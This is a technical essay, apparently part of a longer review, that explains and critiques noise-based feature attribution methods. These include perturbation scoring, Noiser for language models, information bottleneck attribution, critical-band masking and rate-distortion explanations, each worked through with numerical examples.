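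Some studies scale the noise to the value itself. *Development of an interpretable model for foot soft tissue stiffness* shifts each input up and down by 10 per cent, and *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) adds Gaussian noise proportional to each numerical feature's magnitude, to see whether explanations stay stable. The amount of noise then depends on where the scale has its zero. Ten per cent of a body temperature of 37 degrees Celsius is 3.7 degrees, but ten per cent of the same temperature in kelvin, 310, is 31 degrees. In the clinic, noise of 10 per cent would give blood pressure a score of 146 and age a score of 26, mostly because blood pressures are larger numbers than ages.

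The range is also a poor basis for scaling noise when a column has extreme values. Franceschini and colleagues first used noise of up to 0.3 of the range. If both the values and the noise are spread evenly, the noise has 0.6 times the standard deviation of the values. But in Kim and Kang's data, triglyceride levels run from 20 to 1,868, with a median of 112.5. Noise of up to 0.3 of that range could change a typical patient's level by as much as 554 units in either direction, about five times the median.

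Setting the noise to each feature's standard deviation suits questions about the feature's ordinary variation. For questions about measurement error, the noise should match the size of that error instead. If the clinic's blood pressure cuff is typically off by 5 units and its recorded ages are off by at most a year, the scores would be about 25 for blood pressure and at most 1 for age.

**Binary features** need a different kind of noise. Only three people in 4,146 have hepatitis C, so that column's standard deviation is 0.027. If a decision tree splits the column at 0.5, the noise would have to exceed 18 standard deviations to change its answer. At σ = 1 the score would therefore be zero, even if the tree relied completely on the diagnosis. More noise would flip some entries, but it would also fill the column with meaningless values such as 0.4 and −0.7. Switching a chosen share of the entries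 from 0 to 1 or back works better, and that share can be reported as the noise level. *Permutation Importance*, a manual page for the software library ELI5, describes shuffling as the simplest source of suitable replacement values. Shuffling the hepatitis C column would change only about six rows, so the resulting score would fairly measure how much average performance depends on the column but would reveal little about the effect on the three patients.

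**Bounded features**, such as pixel brightness or hours per week, can take impossible values once noise is added. Analysts usually clip these values, moving each one back to the limit it crossed. Clipping weakens the noise unevenly. For a black pixel at the lower limit, half the draws are negative and have no effect, so the average squared change is half of what the analyst intended. The remaining draws all make the pixel brighter, which shifts the column's mean. With extremely strong noise, clipping moves almost every value to one of the two limits, with roughly equal probability. If the noise has a standard deviation of ten times the range, only about 4 per cent of the values end up between the limits. The analyst should therefore report the typical size of the change after clipping along with the nominal σ.

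### Reporting a curve

The sine model shows why scores at a single noise level can mislead. The simplest remedy is to publish scores at several levels. With 20 features and 30 draws per feature at each level, six levels from 0.01 to 3 take 3,601 passes through the data, compared with 601 for one level. If two features' curves of score against σ cross, their order depends on σ and no single ranking is correct.

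The shape of each curve also shows where the small-noise formula stops holding. While it holds, a tenfold increase in σ multiplies the score by 100 under squared error. In the sine model, the score of x2 rises only 44-fold between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, so by σ = 0.1 the noise is wide enough to blur the ripple. Where a curve is flat, more noise no longer increases the error.

Averaging the scores across noise levels would hide these patterns. The sine model's scores at σ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 add up to 1.01 for x1 and 0.17 for x2. x1 has the higher total because the largest noise level contributes most of it, even though x2 scored higher at the other two levels.

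Methods that average gradients over noisy copies of an input have the same difficulty. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, show that gradients exaggerate features that cause fast ripples in a model's output, and that noise filters those ripples out. They prove that changing σ can reverse the order of two pixels in a squared version of SmoothGrad. Plain SmoothGrad also reverses the order of the two inputs in the sine model. At the steepest points of the ripple, its value for x2 falls from 6 without noise to 0.8 at σ = 0.1, while its value for x1 is always 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose either calculating a standard noise level from the model's own mix of fast and slow responses or combining explanations from many levels. A standard level makes results comparable, but they still describe the model's behavior at only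 one noise level.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) had earlier found this trade-off with images in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. Their maps were speckled when they added too little noise and irrelevant to the picture when they added too much. They tried noise levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, roughly the average size of the normalised pixel values. Choosing a separate level for each image gave large improvements.

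*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) found that the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy varies considerably with perturbation strength. Part of a rise in log loss at high σ may therefore come from overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Plotting accuracy beside log loss helps to reveal such overconfidence.

### Noiser: letting the model set the level

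Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, choose the noise level from the model's own behaviour. Their method explains single predictions of language models. Such a model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Noiser treats a token's embedding as one feature and works as follows:

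1. Run the prompt and record the most likely next token and its probability.
2. Draw a noise vector with one standard normal number for each entry of an embedding. Multiply it by a scale k and add it to one token.
3. Use binary search to find the largest k at which the model still predicts the same next token. The search halves the interval of candidate values ten times, which fixes k to within about 0.001.
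4. Repeat this for every token in the prompt, and call the smallest of these limits k_min.
5. Add noise at scale k_min to each token in turn. A token's score is the resulting fall in the probability of the original prediction.

The group uses ten noise vectors to make the results more stable. All tokens share k_min, so they receive the same amount of noise and their scores can be compared. Giving each token its own maximum would bring every token close to changing the prediction, which would even out the differences that the scores should show. *BEACON*, a model that predicts the side effects of drugs, instead learns a separate noise level for each token and uses that level as the measure of importance.

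Binary search relies on the prediction changing once and staying changed as k increases, which isn't guaranteed in a network. If the prediction changes at k = 0.2, changes back at 0.3 and changes again at 0.6, the search may settle on either 0.2 or 0.6.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Noiser on six language models, two each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from half a billion to nine billion parameters. They used three tasks. *Known* contains factual prompts, such as one whose answer is LeBron James's sport. *LongRA* contains related word pairs, such as a country and its capital, with an irrelevant sentence in between. In *WikiBio*, the model continues an encyclopaedia text by ten tokens. For *Known* and *LongRA*, the group kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, which left 661 to 875 per model on *Known* and 140 to 209 on *LongRA*.

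The faithfulness metric sets entries of the token embeddings to zero at random, in proportion to the tokens' scores. It has two parts. The first removes more of the high-scoring tokens and is higher when the model's output changes a lot. The second keeps more of the high-scoring tokens and is higher when the output changes little. Each part is the logarithm of the ratio of its result to the result for random scores, so a sum of zero means that a method's scores did no better than random ones. Noiser had the highest sum of ten methods for every model on every task.

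| Task | Noiser, mean faithfulness | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 1.81 | 0.59, gradient times input |
| LongRA | 5.07 | 3.01, occlusion |
| WikiBio | 5.58 | 3.67, occlusion |

*Occlusion* blanks out one part of the input at a time and measures the change in output. On Known, almost all of Noiser's lead over occlusion comes from the part of the metric that removes high-scoring tokens, where the means are 1.50 and 0.19. The two methods nearly tie on the part that keeps those tokens, at 0.31 and 0.27.

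The group also compared noise levels on Known:

| Noise level | Mean faithfulness |
| --- | --- |
| k_min | 1.81 |
| Norm-bounded, expected length of about 1 | 1.72 |
| Random k | 1.21 |
| Each token's own maximum | 1.17 |
| Norm-bounded, expected largest entry of about 1 | 1.09 |
| k_max, the largest limit of any token | 1.09 |
| k = 1 | 1.09 |

For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, bounding the length gives k = 0.03 and bounding the largest entry gives k = 0.27. The table therefore supports using mild noise, but it doesn't show that k_min is the best way to choose the noise level. Bounding the length needs no search and beat k_min on both Gemma models (1.72 to 1.44 on the smaller, 2.79 to 2.18 on the larger), although the paper describes k_min as consistently the best.

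The last two rows are probably almost the same test. Ten halvings give an accuracy of 0.001 only if the search starts from an interval of length 1, presumably 0 to 1. k_max is then 1 if any token can tolerate the full noise. The noise levels are also in raw units. If the entries of an embedding had a standard deviation of 0.03, k = 1 would be about 33 standard deviations, far above the three that researchers conventionally use to trace facts through language models. Saturation could explain why the strongest levels all have similar scores.

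### Does the faithfulness metric favour mild noise?

The metric also corrupts embeddings, so it may reward methods that corrupt them in a similar way. It sets entries to zero, which can never move an embedding by more than its own length. If that length is about 1, noise with k = 1 moves a 1,024-number embedding about 32 times that far, while the norm-bounded noise moves it about as far as the metric can. Scores from mild noise might then predict the metric's effects better without better describing how the model handles ordinary text.

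*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful with respect to a stated family of interventions if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within a set tolerance. The interventions must also be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text during training. By that standard, Noiser's result of 1.81 applies only to partly zeroed embeddings, which ordinary language models don't encounter in training.

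However, resemblance to the metric can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion also blanks out parts of the input and scores only 0.46 on Known. The size of the scores may also matter. The metric uses each score as a probability of removing or keeping entries, so two methods with identical rankings can get different results. An attribution that gave every token a score of 1 would remove everything in one part of the metric and keep everything in the other, getting a perfect result on both without ranking the tokens. Rescaling all scores to a fixed total would prevent this extreme case.

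The group's other test depends less on such details. They gave the top-ranked half of a prompt's words to a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and asked it for the missing answer. Llama could answer 51 per cent of the Known prompts from occlusion's words and 45 per cent from Noiser's. This *answerability rate* depends only on which words are in the top half, and occlusion had the higher rate on five of the six models. Noiser leads by 0.44 to 0.36 on a related measure, which adds up the scores of the selected words and so favours a method that concentrates its scores on them.

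Answerability also has a weakness, because it shows which words are informative to the larger model, not which ones the tested model used. But it doesn't use damaged embeddings. Running it at k = 1, at the norm-bounded levels, and at k_min would show whether mild noise selects better words or only raises the faithfulness score.

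## Relevance as the amount of noise an input can bear

Noiser's search for k reverses the noise test: it fixes the permitted damage and looks for the amount of noise that causes it. An analyst can do the same with a whole dataset. A feature's *noise tolerance* is the most noise that can be added to it before the model's performance falls below a set threshold. The feature with the lowest tolerance ranks first. If S_j(σ) is the noise score of feature j and τ is the permitted rise in loss, the tolerance is the largest σ up to which S_j stays at or below τ.

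In the clinic model, suppose the doctors can accept a loss of 25, which means predictions that miss severity by about 5 points. They can then accept errors of 5 years in age, 5 units in blood pressure, and any size in exposure. These errors are 0.42 standard deviations for age and 0.38 for blood pressure, so the ranking is the same as before.

### What fixing the loss gains and costs

Setting a permitted error helps most when a single σ suits none of the features. For the classifier sign(2x1 + x2), very strong noise made the two features look equally important. If the analyst instead permits a 10 per cent error, the noise can reach σ = 0.36 on x1 and 0.73 on x2. With a 25 per cent error, the limits are 1.1 and 2.2. Each feature gets only enough noise to reach the permitted error, so neither saturates and the ratio of the limits stays at two.

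The analyst still has to choose τ, and that choice can also reverse a ranking. In the sine model, f = x1 + 0.3 sin(20 x2), the tolerances are:

| Permitted rise in loss | Tolerance of x1 | Tolerance of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | unlimited |

Noise in x2 can never raise the loss by more than 0.09, so when τ is above 0.09, any amount of noise in x2 is acceptable and x1 ranks first. I still think τ is easier to choose than σ, because people who use a model often know how large an error they can accept, and one value of τ works for every feature, regardless of units.

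With 20 features, ten halvings of the interval and 30 draws at each step, finding the tolerances by binary search takes 6,001 passes through the data, about ten times as many as the ordinary test. Reading the tolerances off a curve of the loss at six noise levels takes fewer passes and also shows any dips, which can mislead a binary search.

Other methods use optimisation to adjust the noise in all the features at once and find the most total noise the model can bear. This is faster when there are thousands of features, but each feature's tolerance depends on how much noise the others receive.

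### Critical-band masking

Hearing researchers used noise tolerance long before machine learning researchers did. Harvey Fletcher's *Auditory Patterns* (1940) used noise to find the frequency bands through which people hear. Noise hides a tone only if it contains frequencies close to the tone's, so adding noise to one band at a time shows which frequencies a listener relies on. In 1994, Solomon and Pelli applied this technique, *critical-band masking*, to the recognition of printed letters.

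Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used it to compare 14 people with 76 image networks. The features in this experiment are bands of *spatial frequency*, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. The experiment went as follows:

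1. Convert 1,100 photographs to grey and reduce their contrast to 20 per cent, so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white.
2. Filter Gaussian noise into one of seven bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Each band is one *octave* wide, meaning that its top frequency is double its bottom one.
3. Add the noise at one of five strengths: 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16.
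4. Ask the person or network to choose among 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven.
5. For each band, find the strength at which accuracy falls to 50 per cent.
6. Fit a bell curve to the seven thresholds and measure its width at half its height.

The human band was 1.00 octave wide, in line with earlier results for letters and striped patterns. The networks' bands ranged from 2.30 octaves, for the network ViT-B, to 5.98. The paper describes this as two to four times the human width, although the widest is nearly six times. The network with the widest band had undergone *adversarial training*, which uses images altered on purpose to fool the network. More of this training protected networks against deliberate attacks but also widened their bands, exposing them to noise at frequencies that people can ignore.

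However, the width measures more than the choice of frequencies. Before fitting the curve, Subramanian and colleagues convert the thresholds to steps: 0 for anything above 0.16, 1 for 0.16, 2 for 0.08, 3 for 0.04 and 4 for 0.02. Suppose observer Q tolerates a quarter as much noise as observer P in every band.

| Band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P's threshold | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
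| P's steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Q's threshold | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Q's steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

P and Q favour the same frequencies to the same degree, but P's curve is about two octaves wide at half its height and Q's is about four. Some of the networks' extra width could therefore come from a lower tolerance of noise in general. The fixed mark of 50 per cent has a similar effect. A network that starts at 55 per cent on the clean grey images needs little noise in any band to drop to that mark, because it has only 5 points to lose, compared with 45 for a network that starts at 95 per cent.

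The networks' thresholds are also imprecise. Each combination of band and strength had fewer than 40 images, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 8 points. That error is too large for ranking similar networks, but it would not produce a gap in the same direction for all 76 networks.

An experimenter can also filter a band out of the image instead of adding noise to it. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two approaches give different results in people. As with noise and shuffling, how much noise a band can tolerate and how much loss removing it causes are separate quantities.

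### The information bottleneck method

Critical-band masking needs many images and gives one profile for the whole set. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, find the tolerable noise for every region of a single image. An image network works in layers, each of which passes a grid of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. The method adds noise to these activations, not to the pixels:

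1. Choose a layer partway through the trained network. Run many images through the network and record the mean and standard deviation of every activation in that layer.
2. For the image in question, replace each activation R with Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with that activation's own mean and standard deviation. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes.
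3. Start with λ at about 0.993 everywhere.
4. Adjust all the λ values to reduce L_CE + βL_I. L_CE is the log loss for the target category, L_I measures how much information still passes, and β sets the exchange rate between them.
5. After ten adjustments, calculate how much information passes at each activation. Add up the values at each position in the grid and stretch the result to the size of the image.

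Each map takes ten adjustments, and each adjustment uses ten copies of the image with different noise, for a total of 100 runs of the network. The network's weights never change. Slightly blurring the λ values prevents a grid pattern that the network's structure would otherwise cause.

Schulz and colleagues reduce the signal while adding noise because the later layers were trained on activations of a certain size. The mixture keeps the mean but not the variance. If R and ε both have a variance of 1, the variance of Z at λ = 0.5 is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The later layers therefore receive values with the usual variance only where λ is close to 0 or 1.

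### One activation worked by hand

The information measure compares two bell curves: the distribution of Z for this image, and the distribution of pure noise. If they are identical, Z reveals nothing about the activation. The comparison is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Let r be the activation's standardised value, its distance from its mean in standard deviations. Z then has a mean of λr and a standard deviation of 1 − λ, the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the divergence is

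−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r²] − ½.

For r = 1 and λ = 0.5, this gives 0.693 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.443. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts the result to *bits*, so the activation scores 0.64 bits. One bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer.

The score depends on r as well as λ. At λ = 0.5, an activation at its mean (r = 0) scores 0.46 bits and one at r = 3 scores 2.1 bits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the noise scale at each location as the attribution, but the maps that Schulz and colleagues publish show the score in bits. Two regions with the same noise can look different on these maps because one has activations farther from their means.

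A small example shows how the optimisation chooses λ. Suppose the output changes by w for each unit of change in the activation, r = 1, and the loss is the average squared change in the output, which comes to 2w²(1 − λ)². Adding β times the divergence and finding the minimum gives:

| Weight w | λ at β = 1 | Bits at β = 1 | λ at β = 4 | Bits at β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
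| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

An activation with no weight becomes pure noise, and a heavier weight lets more information through. In this case, raising β lowers the scores without changing their order. β therefore replaces the permitted loss. The analyst no longer chooses σ but still chooses how much accuracy a bit of information is worth.

### Why L_I is an upper bound

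The exact quantity of interest is the *mutual information* I[R, Z], which is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about R on average. It compares p(z|r), the distribution of Z for a given activation, with p(z), the distribution of Z over all images. Nobody can calculate p(z) for a real network, because that would mean averaging over every activation pattern the network might produce. Schulz and colleagues substitute the noise distribution q(z). Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm gives

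I[R, Z] = E[log p(z|r)/q(z)] − E[log p(z)/q(z)].

The first average is L_I, and the other is the divergence between p(z) and q(z). Because a divergence is never negative, L_I is at least as large as the mutual information.

If r in the example varies across images as a standard normal variable and λ is always 0.5, L_I averages 0.64 bits. The true mutual information is exactly 0.5 bits, because the signal and the noise in Z have equal variance. The remaining 0.14 bits is the divergence between p(z), whose variance is 0.5, and q(z), whose variance is 1.

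The bound applies to the average over images, so a single score can be too low. At r = 3, comparing Z with its true distribution gives 3.4 bits instead of 2.1. The bound is also very loose for a whole layer, because q(z) treats the activations as independent and so counts information shared by neighbouring activations more than once.

### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues conclude that the network does not need a region with a score of zero to classify the image correctly. The formula supports this, since the divergence is zero only at λ = 0, where the method replaces the region's activations with pure noise. If a check after the optimisation shows that the network still gives the right answer, that directly demonstrates that it did not need the region.

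The paper acknowledges that a score of zero doesn't show that the network ignored the region when no noise was present. For example, a photograph might show two dogs, each adding 3 to the network's evidence for "dog". With both dogs, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8 per cent. With one dog it is 95.3 per cent, and the log loss is only 0.046 higher. If the penalty for letting the second dog's information through is larger than that, the optimisation replaces the dog with noise and gives it a score of zero, even though the network was using it in the original photograph.

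The paper's abstract extends the guarantee to scores close to zero, which is less safe because small scores add up. A background of 400 grid positions that score 0.05 bits each could pass 20 bits in total, while naming one of 1,000 categories takes only about 10 bits. The guarantee also applies to activations, not pixels. Each activation in a middle layer responds to a patch of the image, so pixels beneath a zero on the stretched map may have influenced neighbouring activations that did get through.

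### How well the maps performed

Schulz and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16. One test used 11,849 images in which a hand-drawn box around the object covered less than a third of the image. If the box contained n pixels, the score was the share of the n highest-rated pixels that lay inside it. On ResNet-50, the bottleneck method scored 0.620. The next-best method, GuidedGrad-CAM, which combines two gradient-based maps, scored 0.468, and random maps scored 0.167. On VGG-16, the bottleneck method scored 0.593 and the next-best method scored 0.441.

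The margin is large, but the test measures agreement with the people who drew the boxes. As the paper points out, a network might recognise a locomotive by its tracks, and a correct map of that network would score badly.

The other main comparison replaced tiles of the image in ranked order, once from the most relevant tile and once from the least, and measured the area between the two performance curves. The method and GuidedGrad-CAM nearly tied on ResNet-50. With small tiles the method scored 0.572 and GuidedGrad-CAM 0.565, and with larger tiles they scored 0.571 and 0.577. The group chose β, the layer and the other settings by searching for the best result on this measure, but ran the rival methods with their authors' suggested settings, so the near tie is weak evidence for the method. The bounding-box result is stronger in this respect because the group did not tune for it.

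Changing β had these effects on ResNet-50, where k is the number of activations in the layer:

| β | L_I per activation | Accuracy with the noise in place (%) | Bounding-box score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | – | 76.0 | – |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3 | – |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100 | 0.606 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4 | 0.620 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7 | 0.574 |

When β is 1000/k, the noise removes everything and the map is blank. Between 1/k and 100/k, the bounding-box score changes little even though the amount of information changes 13-fold, so the ranking of regions seems fairly robust to β.

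The accuracy column shows that noise, surprisingly, raised accuracy from 76 to over 98 per cent. This happened because the optimisation is given the right category and removes whatever counts against it. For an image that the network ordinarily gets wrong, the map shows evidence that could have produced the right answer rather than the evidence behind the network's actual answer. To investigate a mistake, it is better to set the target to the network's own prediction.

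The bit values call for some caution. At the starting value of λ, the formula gives 5.0 per activation before conversion to bits, but the paper's table reports 2.5, so one of them seems to be wrong by a factor of two. The totals are also far larger than any prediction requires. ResNet-50 has about 400,000 activations at this depth, so 0.098 per activation adds up to roughly 39,000 bits. The maps measure all the information that gets through the noise, and the network doesn't need most of it to identify the category.

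### Moving the noise to the input

Adding noise directly to the pixels would avoid stretching a coarse grid over the image, but the original method works badly on pixels. Its bell-curve approximation q(z) is reasonable for deep layers but poor for early ones, where it makes L_I much too large. The optimisation then adds so much noise that it hides relevant features as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a photograph of a broom. As the bottleneck moves towards the input, the broom fades from the map and the information spreads evenly over the picture.

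The InputIBA version first solves the original problem in a deep layer. It then looks for a mask on the pixels such that the early layers, given the noised image, reproduce the noised activations found in the deep layer. A second network, trained to tell the two sets of activations apart, guides this search. Finally, InputIBA optimises another mask on the pixels, using the previous one as a starting assumption. One image takes 24 seconds on a single graphics processor.

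On a localisation measure that also accounts for how the scores are spread, InputIBA reached 0.476, the original method 0.356, and the best competing methods 0.421. InputIBA also works for text. In a network that processes film reviews word by word, the original method gave high scores to every word of an example review, while InputIBA picked out relevant ones.

The improvement weakens the guarantee, though. In the new formula, a pixel that the first mask lets through completely adds nothing to the information term, even if the final mask also leaves it untouched. A value of zero therefore no longer means that noise replaced the pixel. The proof of the upper bound also fails, because it requires a comparison distribution that doesn't depend on the image. InputIBA's maps show the final mask instead of bits, and their ranking comes partly from the deep layer.

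### Noise in words

Guan and colleagues had already applied a similar idea to text in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (2019). They add Gaussian noise to a word's activations, fit the noise's standard deviation for each word, and use it to estimate how much of the word's information reaches the prediction.

*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the measure to show which category a word supports. The extended measure averages the signed change in the model's output over the noise draws. If noise lowers the probability of a category on average, the word is counted as supporting that category. This can mislabel words in a simple model. Suppose the probability comes from a weighted sum of the words, and one word has a weight of 2 and another has −2. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so adding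 it to either word pulls the probability towards 50 per cent by the same average amount. If the prediction was 90 per cent, the measure would label both words as supporting it. Deep networks may respond less symmetrically, but the sign still needs a separate check, such as deleting the word.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, point out that Guan's group gave no quantitative evaluation. They put Schulz's bottleneck into BERT, a language model with 12 layers, and removed the top-ranked 11 per cent of tokens. These are the resulting falls in the probability of the target category:

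| Task | Bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| The same question, smaller dataset (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path to the input, and LIME fits a simple model around one prediction. The bottleneck clearly outperforms both on the reviews and on MNLI but ranks below them on news topics. The results also depend on which layer receives the noise. On film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best rankings, and the comparison used layer 9. By that depth BERT has mixed each token with its context, so the score at a word's position may partly reflect the relevance of neighbouring words.

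### Keeping a few features and randomising the rest

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, allow only two levels of noise. Each feature either keeps its value or receives a random one, and the relevant features are the smallest set that keeps the output nearly constant when held fixed. The *distortion* D(S) of a set S is half the average squared change in output when every feature outside S is random. The *rate* R(ε) is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε. Both names come from data compression, which aims to describe a signal briefly without losing too much of it.

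For f = 2x1 + x2 at the point x1 = x2 = 1, with standard normal replacements, fixing only x1 gives a distortion of 1, fixing only x2 gives 4, and fixing neither gives 7. If the permitted distortion is between 1 and 4, the relevant feature is x1 alone. From 4 up to 7, fixing either feature is enough, so the definition no longer determines which is more relevant.

With many features, finding the smallest set is extremely hard. An image of a digit with 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets of pixels. Macdonald and colleagues show that the problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which researchers believe to be considerably harder than NP. They also show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest than the full set of features is. These are worst-case results, so a practical method can still do well on ordinary networks, but nobody can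 guarantee that the set it finds is close to the smallest.

The practical method gives each feature a score s between 0 and 1, mixes the feature's value with noise as s × value + (1 − s) × noise, and minimises the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. The bottleneck method uses the same mixture, but here the penalty measures how much of each feature remains rather than how much information passes through. To avoid repeated sampling, the method passes the mean and variance of the noised input through the network layer by layer, treating each layer's values as normally distributed.

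Macdonald and colleagues tested their method by starting from a random image and restoring pixels in ranked order. On handwritten digits, the distortion fell faster than with any of seven rival methods. On colour photographs, it fell fastest when few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better later. The test used 50 images from each dataset. It measured almost the same quantity that the method minimises, so it mainly shows that the optimisation works.

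In later work, *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) has the analyst set the number of features, which is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, and then minimises the distortion. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) applies the rate-distortion approach to any model with gradients. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes CartoonX, an extension that scores parts of a different representation of the image instead of single pixels.

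### The largest harmless box

*Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation* (Hara, Ikeno and colleagues, 2018) uses ranges instead of random noise. Each feature x_i may decrease by at most u_i and increase by at most v_i, and the predicted category must stay the same for every combination of changes within those limits. The method maximizes the total width of the ranges, and features with narrow ranges are the relevant ones. This condition is stricter than one based on average loss, because a single combination that changes the category violates it.

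Checking every combination is impossible, so Hara and colleagues replace the network with its gradient at the image and cap each movement at a small δ. This makes the search a *linear programme*, a standard problem with fast solvers. But the widths it returns can be misleading. Suppose the predicted category scores 3 points above the only other category, and each unit of movement in the harmful direction reduces that lead by 2 points for x1 and 1 point for x2. The programme maximises total width, so it widens the range of x2 first. If δ = 3, x2 may move by 3, which uses up the lead, and x1 may not move at all. If δ = 1, both may move by 1 and appear equally relevant. A wide range indicates a gentle slope, but the ratio between two widths depends mostly on the cap.

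Hara and colleagues tested the method on 200 animal photographs with VGG-16, giving all the pixels in each 8 by 8 patch the same range within a colour channel. Few classifications changed even after they greyed out the half of the pixels with the lowest scores. In one photograph the method highlighted a bear's whole body, while other methods highlighted only the head. Hara and colleagues suggest that altering the body could also have changed the category, which is what this definition is meant to detect.

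### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps the bottleneck and tries to correct its dependence on β, on random draws and on a reliable target. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025), which studies models that match images with captions, argues that sampled noise makes the explanations vary between runs and that different values of β can give entirely different ones. In its example, an earlier bottleneck method keeps highlighting a cat's face when the subject is a dog.

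A model of this kind has no category label, so the caption serves as the target. If the caption is wrong, the optimisation still searches for regions that support it. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call the result a forced explanation. Their method trains a small additional network to predict how unreliable each image–caption pair is. The method adds stronger noise for an unreliable pair and gives less weight to matching the caption.

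They measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the labelled object, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. With correct captions, TIB scored 16.3 and the best earlier method 14.2. With captions altered to contain errors, the scores were 11.8 and 8.7. TIB's lead is larger with the altered captions, which fits the explanation. However, an overlap of 16 per cent is low for a correct caption. For every type of caption, the results were worse when the noise level was fixed rather than predicted.

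*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) applies the method to video. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Resource Allocations for MIMO Semantic Communication*, use it to send compressed images by radio. They treat the injected noise as a model of the noise in a radio channel, so a feature's score indicates how clean a channel it needs, and they divide the transmitter's power accordingly. Noise tolerance matters directly in this use because the channel adds real noise to the features.

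*IBCircuit* (2026) looks for *circuits*, the sets of components in a network that carry out a particular task. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes the method as learning a mask over the components while preserving performance on the task. IBCircuit needs only the ordinary prompts, whereas many circuit methods compare each prompt with a corrupted version of it. A component that the mask removes may still contribute when the whole network is running.

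## Inputs that duplicate each other or act together

In the photograph with two dogs, the second dog could score zero because the first was enough for the network to output "dog". Noise tests that alter one input at a time can likewise miss an input if another supplies the same information. They also can't show whether two inputs matter separately or only in combination.

### Two copies of one input

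Suppose a hospital database stores one blood test under two names, so that x2 is an exact copy of x1. Both columns are standardised, and the target equals x1. Three different models then predict every patient perfectly:

| Model | Noise in x1 | Noise in x2 | Same noise in both | Separate noise in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | σ² | 0 | σ² | σ² |
| 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.25σ² | 0.25σ² | σ² | 0.5σ² |
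| 11x1 − 10x2 | 121σ² | 100σ² | σ² | 221σ² |

These models make the same predictions on any held-out data, because their outputs differ only when x1 and x2 differ. The single scores are correct for each formula, but which formula the model learns depends on the training method. A penalty on squared weights, for example, favours the even split. The last model can be written as x1 + 10(x1 − x2). *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) notes that including the difference between two perfectly correlated inputs doesn't affect a model's performance until something breaks the link between them. Adding noise to one copy breaks that link.

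Adding the same noise to both copies gives σ² for all three models, because each model's weights add up to 1. This imitates a laboratory error that occurs before the database copies the result. Separate noise imitates two instruments with independent errors, which partly cancel when a model weights the copies equally.

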